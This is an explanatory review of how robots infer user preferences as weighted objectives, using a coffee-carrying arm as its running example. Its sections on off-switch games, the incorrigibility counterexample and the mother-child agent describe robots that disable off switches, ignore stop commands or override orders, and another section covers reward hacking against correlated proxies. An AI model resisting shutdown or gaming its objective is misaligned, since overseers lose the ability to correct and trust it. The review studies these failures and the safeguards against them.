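The theorem is more useful for identifying a risk with the coffee arm than for predicting what the arm will do. If the arm has no feature for distance from the person's face, the planner can reduce that distance only until the cup touches the face, and a single short trip gives it limited scope to do so. But the theorem's reasoning still applies. If passing closer to the face lets the arm keep the cup even slightly lower or further from the laptop, the planner will take the closer path. The objective creates no such pressure when the omitted feature doesn't compete with the listed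 ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the guaranteed loss disappears if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged or if the person can keep revising the objective.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Software that infers weights from behaviour also relies on a model of how people behave. Skalse and Abate asked how far a small error in that model can distort the inferred objective. Their work is purely mathematical, with no robots or participants. They measure the difference between two objectives on a scale from 0, where both rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where they rank it in opposite orders. Two unrelated objectives are about 0.5 apart.

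One result concerns discounting, which means counting a reward for less the further in the future it lies. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value. Suppose a robot can carry the cup straight to the table or stop at a counter on the way. Its objective is then changed to add 91 points for going to the counter and subtract 100 points for going on from there to the table. If the discount factor is 0.91, the 100 points count as 91 and the two changes cancel out, so software that assumes this factor can't tell from a person's behaviour whether the objective includes them. If the factor is 0.90, the changes add 1 point to every trip by way of the counter, or 10 points if both numbers are ten times as large.

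Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred objective about as far from the right one as an unrelated objective. Any error in the software's model of what each action leads to can have the same effect.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses between two paths that differ only by 5 points of laptop distance. With a laptop weight of 0.001, the person takes the path farther from the laptop 50.1% of the time, and with a weight of −0.001, 49.9%. A slight misjudgement of how often the person takes each path would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if the overall size of the objective is fixed to rule out such tiny weights.

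A wrong β, however, does no harm in this analysis, a result from Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the weighted-sum model, it only rescales all the learned weights together. The result assumes unlimited data and lets the software rescale the whole objective. The tired user's robot in the first example had a single demonstration and only two candidate weights, so a high β could make one careless demonstration much more persuasive. The result also covers only a single β for everything, whereas Ana needed a different one for each feature.

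The negative results describe the worst case, and one bad pair of objectives is enough to prove them. The example with the counter also requires an objective that can give any number of points to any movement. A neural network that learns a whole objective may be able to do that, but an arm with three features can't represent 91 points for reaching the counter. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible objectives might avoid some of these problems, provided that the set contains the right objective. If a feature is missing, the set doesn't contain the right objective.

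According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning if errors in the inferred objective aren't roughly proportional to errors in the model of the person. In their own paper, Skalse and Abate recommend using the method cautiously, examining what it has learned and combining it with other kinds of data. For a robot with a short feature list, this milder conclusion seems better supported.

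### Better planners and worse results

The examples so far assume that the robot always finds the best behaviour under its objective. Many robots and simulated agents don't, and a weaker search can hide a faulty objective. In the first room, a robot with a learned weight of 0.7 still takes the right route, B, if its planner never finds route A. If an upgraded planner finds A, the robot switches to it abruptly, because A's learned cost is 1.42 and B's is 1.47. Under the intended weight, the switch raises the cost from 1.50 to 1.60, so the better planner gives the user a worse result.

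Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with simulated agents that controlled cars in traffic, set restrictions during a COVID epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained the agents on nine deliberately wrong objectives and scored their behaviour with the right ones. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, in some cases ten-thousandfold.

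| Error in the objective | Objectives tested | True score fell as networks grew | Behaviour changed abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight on a relevant feature | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different or missing feature | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Feature measured in too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest abrupt change happened where cars joined a motorway. The right objective included short average journeys, and the wrong one replaced this with high average speed. Small networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Average speed went up because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped car made the average journey longer.

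A wrong weight that looks harmless with a larger network can still do damage when the agent improves in some other way. The only wrong weight in this table that did damage as the networks grew was too small a penalty for changing lanes. But when Pan and colleagues gave longer training to the Riverraid agent with too small a penalty for jerky movement, its true score rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely scored about the same on the wrong objective but worse on the right one.

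The researchers chose these nine errors themselves, so the table doesn't show how often wrong weights cause trouble in general. They used no physical robots. However, a software update can improve a home robot's planner without anyone changing the robot's weights.

### Objectives that agree only on familiar behaviour

In most of these simulations, the wrong objective was positively correlated with the right one, even when the agent trained on it behaved badly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. The definition starts with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, such as how people usually drive. A proxy (the objective the agent receives) is r-correlated if its scores and the true scores have a correlation of r, above zero, in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises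 such a proxy and ends up with a lower true score than the base policy.

This definition allows the two objectives to differ by any amount in situations that rarely arise under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down under optimisation in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and glucose control, and in training language models on people's feedback. The same could happen if a user checks the coffee arm's weights only on ordinary motions. The weights may rank those well and still give a high score to a bad motion that nobody has seen. The spoon that went past the mouth in Tien and colleagues' simulated feeding task is an example from robotics.

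Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how bad the true result could be for a given correlation:

gain in true score ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Both gains are average increases over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the scores under that policy. The gain on the proxy is g. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the share of time the agent spends in each situation differs from the share under the base policy. It is zero when the shares match and grows as the agent spends more time in situations that are rare under the base policy.

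For example, the correlation might be 0.9 and the proxy gain 1. If the agent spends all its time in situations that make up half of the base policy's time, χ² is 1, and the true score must improve by at least 0.9. If those situations make up only a tenth of the base policy's time, χ² is 9. The lower limit is then 0.9 − 0.44 × 2.83, or about −0.33, so the true score could fall despite the same proxy gain. If the agent enters situations that never arise under the base policy, the correlation gives no guarantee about the true score.

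Liu and colleagues also have a version for weighted sums of features. For a given behaviour, it finds the weights that give the lowest true score while still fitting the correlation. These weights show which features the behaviour is most vulnerable on. For example, if the worst case for the coffee arm put a large weight on laptop distance, a user would know to check that feature first.

The researchers trained agents to do well in the worst case and tested them only in simulation, in five settings. These agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But the version that relied on a feature list lost some of its advantage when the right objective included features outside that list. In the epidemic simulation, for instance, the agents' objective left out the political cost of restrictions.

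The formula also needs a value for r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true scores. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. Their chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. If r is set too high, the guarantee looks stronger than it is, and a user at home has no direct way to check whether it is too high.

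## Will a robot with wrong weights still defer to people?

A user at home can't inspect the coffee arm's weights but can push the arm aside or tell it to stop. The arm in the Berkeley experiments couldn't refuse a correction, because a person could always move it and every push changed its weights. Other robots treat an instruction as evidence about the intended weights, then choose the action that scores best under their updated estimate. If such a robot is confident enough in the wrong weights, it may carry the cup over the laptop even after its user tells it to stop.

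### Why an uncertain robot has a reason to wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot's uncertainty about a person's objective as a game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the robot both receive the reward set by the person's intended weights, but only the person knows those weights. The robot starts with a probability for each possible list of weights and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both players gain when the robot's estimate improves, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

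In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.52 points and a staple at 0.48, they would make two paperclips when working alone. A robot with no other information would conclude only that paperclips are worth more, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 points. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50 points.

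Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same idea to stopping a robot. The robot has planned an action that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can wait for the person's decision, act at once (for example, by disabling its off switch), or switch itself off. The payoffs to both players are:

| Robot's choice | Person presses the switch | Person doesn't press it |
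|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A person who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so a robot that waits keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. The paper proves that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

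Suppose the coffee arm is about to pass over the laptop. The trip is worth 10 points if the user's laptop weight is low and −20 if it is high, and the robot puts the chance of a low weight at 80%. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the user will stop the trip if she objects to it, so the robot waits.

This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column below gives the error rate above which the robot does better by not waiting, assuming the user is as likely to stop a trip she wants as to allow one she doesn't.

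| Robot's confidence that the laptop weight is low | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a user who never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general rule:

advantage of waiting = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(override)

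Sensitivity is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U increases, averaged over the robot's belief. P(override) is the probability that the person reverses what the robot would have done. As the robot learns, σ² and the first term both shrink towards zero. If the person sometimes overrides the robot by mistake, the second term remains, so a confident robot prefers not to wait.

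### Confidence in the wrong weights

A robot can stop deferring even when its confidence is unjustified. In the earlier example, the robot learned a laptop weight that was far too low because Ana hadn't paid attention to the laptop while demonstrating. Suppose the robot is now 99% sure that her laptop weight is low, and assumes that she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 points and waiting for her decision is worth about 9.4, so it carries the cup over the laptop without waiting, even though the trip is worth −20 points by Ana's own weights.

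If Ana says "stop" anyway, the probability of a high laptop weight rises from 1% to 16%. The robot still estimates that continuing is worth about 5.2 points. A second "stop" would raise the probability to 78% and halt the arm if the software treats her two commands as independent evidence. If the software assumes that she has misunderstood the whole trip, the second command adds little evidence. If it assigns zero probability to a high laptop weight, repeating the command will never change its estimate.

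Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds the same problem in an example adapted from Stuart Russell, where an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel or ask its user first. The assistant is 90% confident that the user wants the hotel, and values booking at 40 points and asking first at 40.5. But if it thinks more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, it books without asking. It would still accept free information about what the user wants, but it might then ignore the answer. Neth points out that the off-switch game was meant to avoid the need to write down the right objective. If people's signals can mislead, the designer needs the right starting probabilities instead, and these are presumably just as hard to write down.

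Correct weights don't guarantee deference either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot with private information may do best by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, an arm whose camera shows an empty cup might go ahead with an action that a user who can't see into the cup would stop. Letting the robot and the person exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot's best strategy less deferential. *Human Control* (2023) proves that the robot in the cooperative game shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the robot knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

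*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a counterexample in which the robot's software may contain a mistake. The robot chooses between a risky path and a safe one. The correct score for the risky path is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has reversed the sign, so the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead.

| Outcome | Correct score | Score in the faulty software |
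|---|---|---|
| Risky path, θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky path, θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the person orders, because that path scores more than 1 for either value of θ. In 5% of cases the software is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50 points, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so no strategy gives the person a positive average.

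Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use after the robot has started on the risky path. The switch doesn't help, because under the faulty scores shutting down isn't the best choice for any value of θ, so the software can only treat the command as the person's mistake. Learning more about θ doesn't help either, since a robot certain that θ = 1 expects to gain 54 points from the path that will lose 50. The coffee arm would have the same fault if its laptop weight had the wrong sign and the right one wasn't among the possibilities in its software.

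Carey made up the 10% fault rate and the sizes of the losses, so the example doesn't show how often this would happen. The example also requires the robot to be certain of the wrong sign. If the software had considered both signs, the shutdown command would have been strong evidence for the correct one. Carey argues that designers can't realistically make a robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that wrong starting probabilities cause the same trouble as a wrong sign.

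### When disobedience helps the user

Always obeying has a drawback too. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a repeated game in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot updates its estimate of the weights and then chooses what to do. They measured obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as how much more reward the robot earns on average than it would by obeying.

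If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot never has a negative autonomy advantage, because it chooses the action with the highest average score given everything it has observed, and the ordered action is one of its options. This robot always obeys a person who always gives the best order, but if the person makes mistakes, it eventually does better by disobeying some orders. For example, a robot that has seen a user go around the laptop many times could ignore one order to go over it that the user gave when tired.

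In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's autonomy advantage rose and its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes gained more from an independent robot in the end, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

These results change when the robot's feature list is wrong. With missing features, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. With superfluous features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct list, but still eventually gained the full advantage over a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. But they drew the feature values independently, so no two features consistently changed together. In the earlier comparisons where the arm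 always went around the laptop slowly, the robot could give an extra slowness feature weight that belonged to the laptop feature.

Whether the robot defers also depends on how it estimates the weights. A robot that uses only the weights that best fit the orders makes the same choices even if its β is wrong. It also follows the first order it receives, unless no list of weights could make that order the best choice. A robot that combines the orders with starting probabilities for the weights may choose differently when its β is wrong, and may disobey the first order. The first method is therefore safer early on, although the second earns more reward when its model is right.

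Milli and colleagues use this property to test for missing features. For the first ten orders, the robot simply obeys. After each one, the software checks whether weights estimated from that order alone would have led the robot to choose the same action. With the right features, nearly all orders should pass. An arm whose only feature is closeness to the table would fail the test when a user orders it to level the cup at medium height, because any weight on that feature favours going as low or as high as possible. If too many orders fail, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In simulations with missing features, robots with this test did better than robots without it, and they did just as well when no feature was missing. (Estimating β for each push gives a similar warning for corrections by hand.)

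Carey objects that a faulty robot can pass the test. Suppose the software records "carry the cup level" and "carry the cup tilted" as the same action, "carry the cup", and always performs the tilted version. The user orders a level cup ten times, and the software correctly predicts "carry the cup" each time. Having passed the test, the robot no longer obeys every order automatically, and it tilts the cup. If the software also recorded shutting down and some other action as the same, the robot could ignore shutdown commands permanently.

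*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature or a bug. The mathematical results don't conflict, because Milli and colleagues' guarantee assumes a correct model and Carey's examples use a wrong one. In practice, though, the robot would have to determine whether its model was correct, and the test from Milli and colleagues detects only some faults. They conclude that robots should for now err on the side of obedience.

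### What it costs to make a robot listen

One answer is to keep the robot from becoming certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain. But an arm that never became sure about the laptop would wait for permission on every trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched how much it really didn't know. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

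They also assumed that the robot could learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. If it has another source, it may disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

A robot can stop responding to correction well before it is certain. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

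Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 20%. The person puts a block at the side. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wanted the first shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. The odds of the first shape therefore double from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%, and the robot finishes the second shape. Putting the block on top instead would spoil the first shape immediately. Whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, no move will get the person the shape they want.

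Their remedy has the robot assume that the person chooses a move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this clearly by putting the block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. If the person is perfectly rational, one move makes the robot certain of the right shape, whatever it believed before. However, a user who wanted the second shape but put the block at the side without thinking about signals would get the wrong shape. The method also needs a separate signal for each goal, and the signal must not set back the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it by calculation on this example, without participants.

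Another answer is to let the robot treat some requests as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The robot then has to judge how reliable the person is and how much is at stake. If the coffee arm wrongly obeys a "stop", the user may have to wait for her coffee, but if it wrongly ignores one, she may lose her laptop. A robot whose laptop weight is too low will underestimate how bad it would be to lose the laptop, so its own calculation is a poor guide to when it should disobey.

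The remaining option is to make the robot obey a stop command regardless of its weights. In Carey's example, the person can order the safe path and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. If the software always obeys a shutdown command, this strategy earns 1 point in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if a route avoids the area where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it.

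Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the person gains nothing. If the reward only replaces what the robot expected to earn by continuing, the robot avoids the switch when doing so slightly increases its total reward, and accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would slightly reduce it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves a related result, that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button.

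A reward for obedience is also another weight that can be wrong. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a simulated agent called the child earns reward from its own activity and from responding to a supervisor called the mother. The child can switch the mother off. In the paper's training world, it does better by doing so when the reward for responding to her is less than about 82% of the reward for its own activity.

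*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary numerical score can make a stop command absolute, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The command has to rank above every other objective instead, so that the robot uses its score only to choose among actions that obey. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi (2025) proposed a ranked objective of this kind that provably meets criteria for accepting correction, without requiring the robot to be uncertain about people's preferences.

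An absolute rule also makes the robot obey the toddler, and stopping immediately can be dangerous. If the arm freezes with a tilted cup above the keyboard, it may cause the spill that the user was trying to prevent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the duty to shut down for specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may differ between them. For the coffee arm, the right response to "stop" might be to level the cup and move it clear of the laptop before stopping. A designer would have to specify such exceptions in advance, and could omit one as easily as a feature.

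## What can protect people from a robot that has learned a wrong weight?

An off switch saves the laptop only if someone is watching the arm and reacts in time. Other safeguards work earlier, while the robot is still planning or before anyone relies on it.

### Stated weights as evidence

Suppose a user sets up the coffee arm on a bare table. She adjusts the weights until the motion looks right, settling on 1 for uprightness, 0.5 for closeness to the table and 0 for distance from the laptop, because the room has no laptop. A week later, someone leaves a laptop on the table. A robot that treats the zero as her actual preference carries the cup over the laptop.

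Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot should treat the stated weights as evidence about the intended ones, gathered in the setting where the person chose them. They assume that people tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in that setting. The probability of a list of intended weights θ is then

P(θ | θ̃, M) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β θ·Φ̃) / Z(θ)

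Here θ̃ is the list of weights the person stated, M is the setting, and Φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour those weights produce in M. P(θ) is the probability the robot gave θ beforehand, and β is how good the person is at choosing weights. Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over every list the person could have stated.

If the software records the maximum laptop distance, 10, for every path across the bare table, the laptop weight adds the same amount to the exponent in the numerator and to every exponent inside Z(θ), so it cancels out. The stated zero then leaves the robot as uncertain about the laptop weight as it was before.

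Calculating Z(θ) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible list of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a shortcut. The software works out what the stated weights would make the robot do in the original setting, treats that behaviour as if the person had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst case

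The robot still has to take its uncertainty into account when it chooses a path. Suppose it considers laptop weights of 0 and 0.8 equally likely, and the two paths have the same feature totals as in the first example.

| | Over the laptop | Around the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the laptop weight is 0 | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Score if the laptop weight is 0.8 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| Average score | 13.8 | 13.3 |
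| Lowest score | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Lowest score relative to the bare-table path | −6.4 | −4.9 |

A robot that maximises its average score carries the cup over the laptop. Maximising the average is the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path that does best in its worst case. But this rule also picks the path over the laptop, as the fourth row shows. Both paths score lowest when the laptop's weight is zero, because a positive weight adds points to every path.

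The scores need a reference point, and the best results came from using the behaviour in the original setting, scored with the same weights. Here that is the path across the bare table. It has totals of 9 for uprightness, 10 for laptop distance and 8 for closeness to the table, so it scores 13 with a laptop weight of 0 and 21 with a weight of 0.8. The path over the laptop falls at most 6.4 points short of the reference score and the path around it at most 4.9, so the robot goes around.

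Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world. The designer wrote the objective for a robot crossing dirt and grass to reach a target, but the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. In the harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square, and the designer's objective came from 1,000 examples of the familiar kinds of terrain. Robots using inverse reward design drove into lava substantially less often than robots that took the objective literally. Both did worse when the objective relied on a program that sorted squares into the familiar types. For the robots that took the objective literally, this was because the program could mistake lava for the target. For those using inverse reward design, the inference was harder because the sorted types weren't a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

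The study had no human participants, and the researchers had chosen their planning method after comparing options internally on similar maps. They warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot starts out giving some probability to an objective close to the right one. A robot can use raw measurements to detect that a square on the map looks unfamiliar, but a robot arm with only three features has no measurement it could use to detect a face beside the table.

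Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot becomes too cautious. It avoids lava, but it would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer hadn't mentioned. If a user doesn't care about the laptop, every detour around it loses 2.5 points by that user's weights, and the arm might make similar detours around a newspaper or a bag of shopping. The robot's caution depends on the reference point. If the software compares every path with staying at the start, a sufficiently uncertain robot doesn't move.

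### Asking instead of avoiding

A robot that asks about the laptop doesn't have to avoid it for ever. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop. But the program never picks an overnight flight while she is testing it, so she forgets to penalise those, and it buys an overnight flight on its next purchase.

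Inverse reward design alone wouldn't reveal that Alice will pay more to avoid flying overnight, because her weights show only that the $7 flight was the best one available. The program therefore asks her to choose between two lists of weights that both ignore stops. The first would make it buy a $6 overnight flight, and the second an $8 daytime flight. She reveals her preference by choosing the second, though she would rather have the $7 flight than either. Finding the best of five possible lists has only five possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 rankings.

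In simulations with 20 features, Mindermann and colleagues found that as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions led to better behaviour in new settings than plain inverse reward design did. Questions that the software chose for their information value worked better still. The researchers generated the answers with the same formula that the software used to interpret them, so the tests don't show how well people would answer.

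Their program could ask about overnight flights because the original set of flights included some. On a bare table, every laptop weight produces the same motion, so no comparison of motions there can reveal the right one. The robot has to ask about a scene with a laptop in it, real or simulated, and someone has to think of including the laptop. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes separate weights for several settings, and the software multiplies the evidence from each:

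P(θ | all the lists) ∝ P(θ) · P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) · P(θ̃₂ | θ, M₂) · …

Even one setting with a laptop provides some evidence about the laptop weight. The robot then plans with the average of the likely weights, so remaining uncertainty doesn't make it more careful. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning. Merker and colleagues proposed questions about doubtful features, which serve a similar purpose for robots that learn from demonstrations.

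### Comparing the robot's ranking with the user's

A user can also test the learned weights before relying on the robot. She ranks some recorded motions from best to worst, and the software checks whether the robot's objective ranks them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with the trajectory alignment coefficient, the score that later helped practitioners to tune a lunar lander's weights:

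coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the objective rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the objective, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In the paper's example, an objective gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the objective ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The safe trip, staying parked, the crash and this driving style make six pairs, and most people's ranking would differ from the objective's on only one of them. The coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total, which gives (5 −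 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, which is a weakness when one mistake matters more than the rest. If a user ranks 12 coffee motions, there are 66 pairs. If the objective swaps only her two best motions, the coefficient is still (65 − 1)/66 = 0.97, but a robot choosing among those motions will never pick her favourite. Swapping her two worst motions lowers the coefficient by the same amount but doesn't change what the robot does. The user should therefore look at which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

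Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience tried the coefficient in the food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues had used. In each round, they saw a ranking of 12 recordings and then chose between two objectives.

| What participants saw | Chose the objective that led to better behaviour | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Objectives and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
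| Objectives, coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The researchers took the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient from the task's own measure of success, which they also used to judge the participants' choices. The improvement therefore shows that people can use a good ranking, but not that an ordinary user could produce one. The study also didn't count the time it takes to produce the ranking. In this small grid world, coefficients based on 12 recordings were close to those based on 1,200, but the 12 showed varied behaviour because they came from agents trained on different objectives. Twelve ordinary trips across a tidy table would vary less, so they would be a much weaker test.

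### Test scenes, undo and expiry

Watching the robot in a few well-chosen scenes is less work than ranking motions. In the earlier examples with routes past a laptop, a robot with a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 failed only in the third room, where the choice switches at 0.95. A fourth room could have one route of length 1.0 and closeness 2.0 and another of length 3.1 and closeness 0, so that the choice switches at 1.05. A robot that takes the second route in the third room and the first route in the fourth must have a weight between 0.95 and 1.05. Even a hundred scenes with switching points far from 1 would test this weight less well than these two rooms.

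Software can search for such scenes in simulation, but the user still has to notice when the robot chooses badly. The evidence that people can notice this is indirect. Rani and colleagues' participants matched an objective to one of three videos more than 90% of the time, but spotting a fault that nobody has pointed out is probably harder. Muslimani and colleagues add that testing this way takes a lot of resources if the robot has to be retrained for every candidate objective, and that it can lead to the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

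An undo button helps when the user notices a fault soon after causing it. In the earlier example, five clumsy pushes lowered the uprightness weight from 0.80 to 0.20, and the user needed five more corrections to restore it. If the software saves the weights before each push, she can restore them all in one step. But undoing all five pushes also returns the table weight from 1.70 to 0.20, so she loses the change she wanted. Listing each weight separately would let her keep one change and reverse the other, as long as she can tell the two weights apart.

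Expiry would help with mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose the software halves the distance between each weight and its starting value every night. After three nights, the uprightness weight is back up to about 0.73, but the table weight has fallen to about 0.39, so the cup is too high again. The user could confirm the changes she wants to keep, but she would have to answer more questions. The case for undo and expiry is based mainly on reasoning like this, not on experiments with users.

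### Limits that no user input may change

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one feature can outweigh any loss on another. This is reasonable for laptop distance against cup height, which users may trade off as they like. It isn't reasonable for burns. A manufacturer can treat distance from a person's face as a limit instead:

maximise θ·Φ(ξ), but only over paths that keep the cup at least 30 cm from any face

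The 30 cm limit is an invented example. The user can still change every weight, but no push, instruction or demonstration can make the planner consider a path that breaks the limit. If no path meets it, the arm has to stop or ask for help. A stop command that overrides the robot's score works the same way.

Some limits can be adjustable in only one direction. For example, a user might be able to lower the arm's top speed from the factory setting but not raise it. Owners of many robot vacuum cleaners can draw no-go zones on a map of their home, and a similar zone around the desk would protect the laptop even if the robot had learned a weight of zero for the laptop.

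Limits also have weaknesses. A limit on distance from faces does nothing if the camera misses a face, and a zone drawn around the desk doesn't protect the laptop once someone moves it to the sofa. If the manufacturer chooses a bad limit, the user can't correct it. For example, an arm that must stay 30 cm from every face can't hold a cup to the lips of someone who is unable to lift it. Fixed limits therefore suit harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid, and a robot that helps this person drink would need a different limit.

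### What safety rules require

The international standard ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers, and requires designers to eliminate these robots' hazards or reduce the risk to an acceptable level. By June 2026, ISO had a replacement for service robots in its approval phase, with safety requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. Both describe safety in terms of hazards, so a wrong weight that leads the robot to ruin a laptop keyboard is less of a concern under them than one that leads it to bring hot coffee close to someone's face, though the user may mind both.

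The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), deals more directly with learning. It requires machines whose behaviour evolves through machine learning to stay within defined limits. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of these are safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour that ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

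Under the Regulation, a safety function is one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A learned weight seems to fit this definition if the manufacturer relies on it to keep hot coffee away from people, but probably doesn't if a fixed limit already does this and the weight only adjusts how much extra room the user gets. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learned preferences separate from fixed limits.

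It is less clear whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its learning ends before sale. Intertek (2025) says it may, because the unpredictability comes from the training. On that reading, most machine-learned components in machinery would face the stricter requirements. Intertek sells testing services, so it has an interest in a broad reading.

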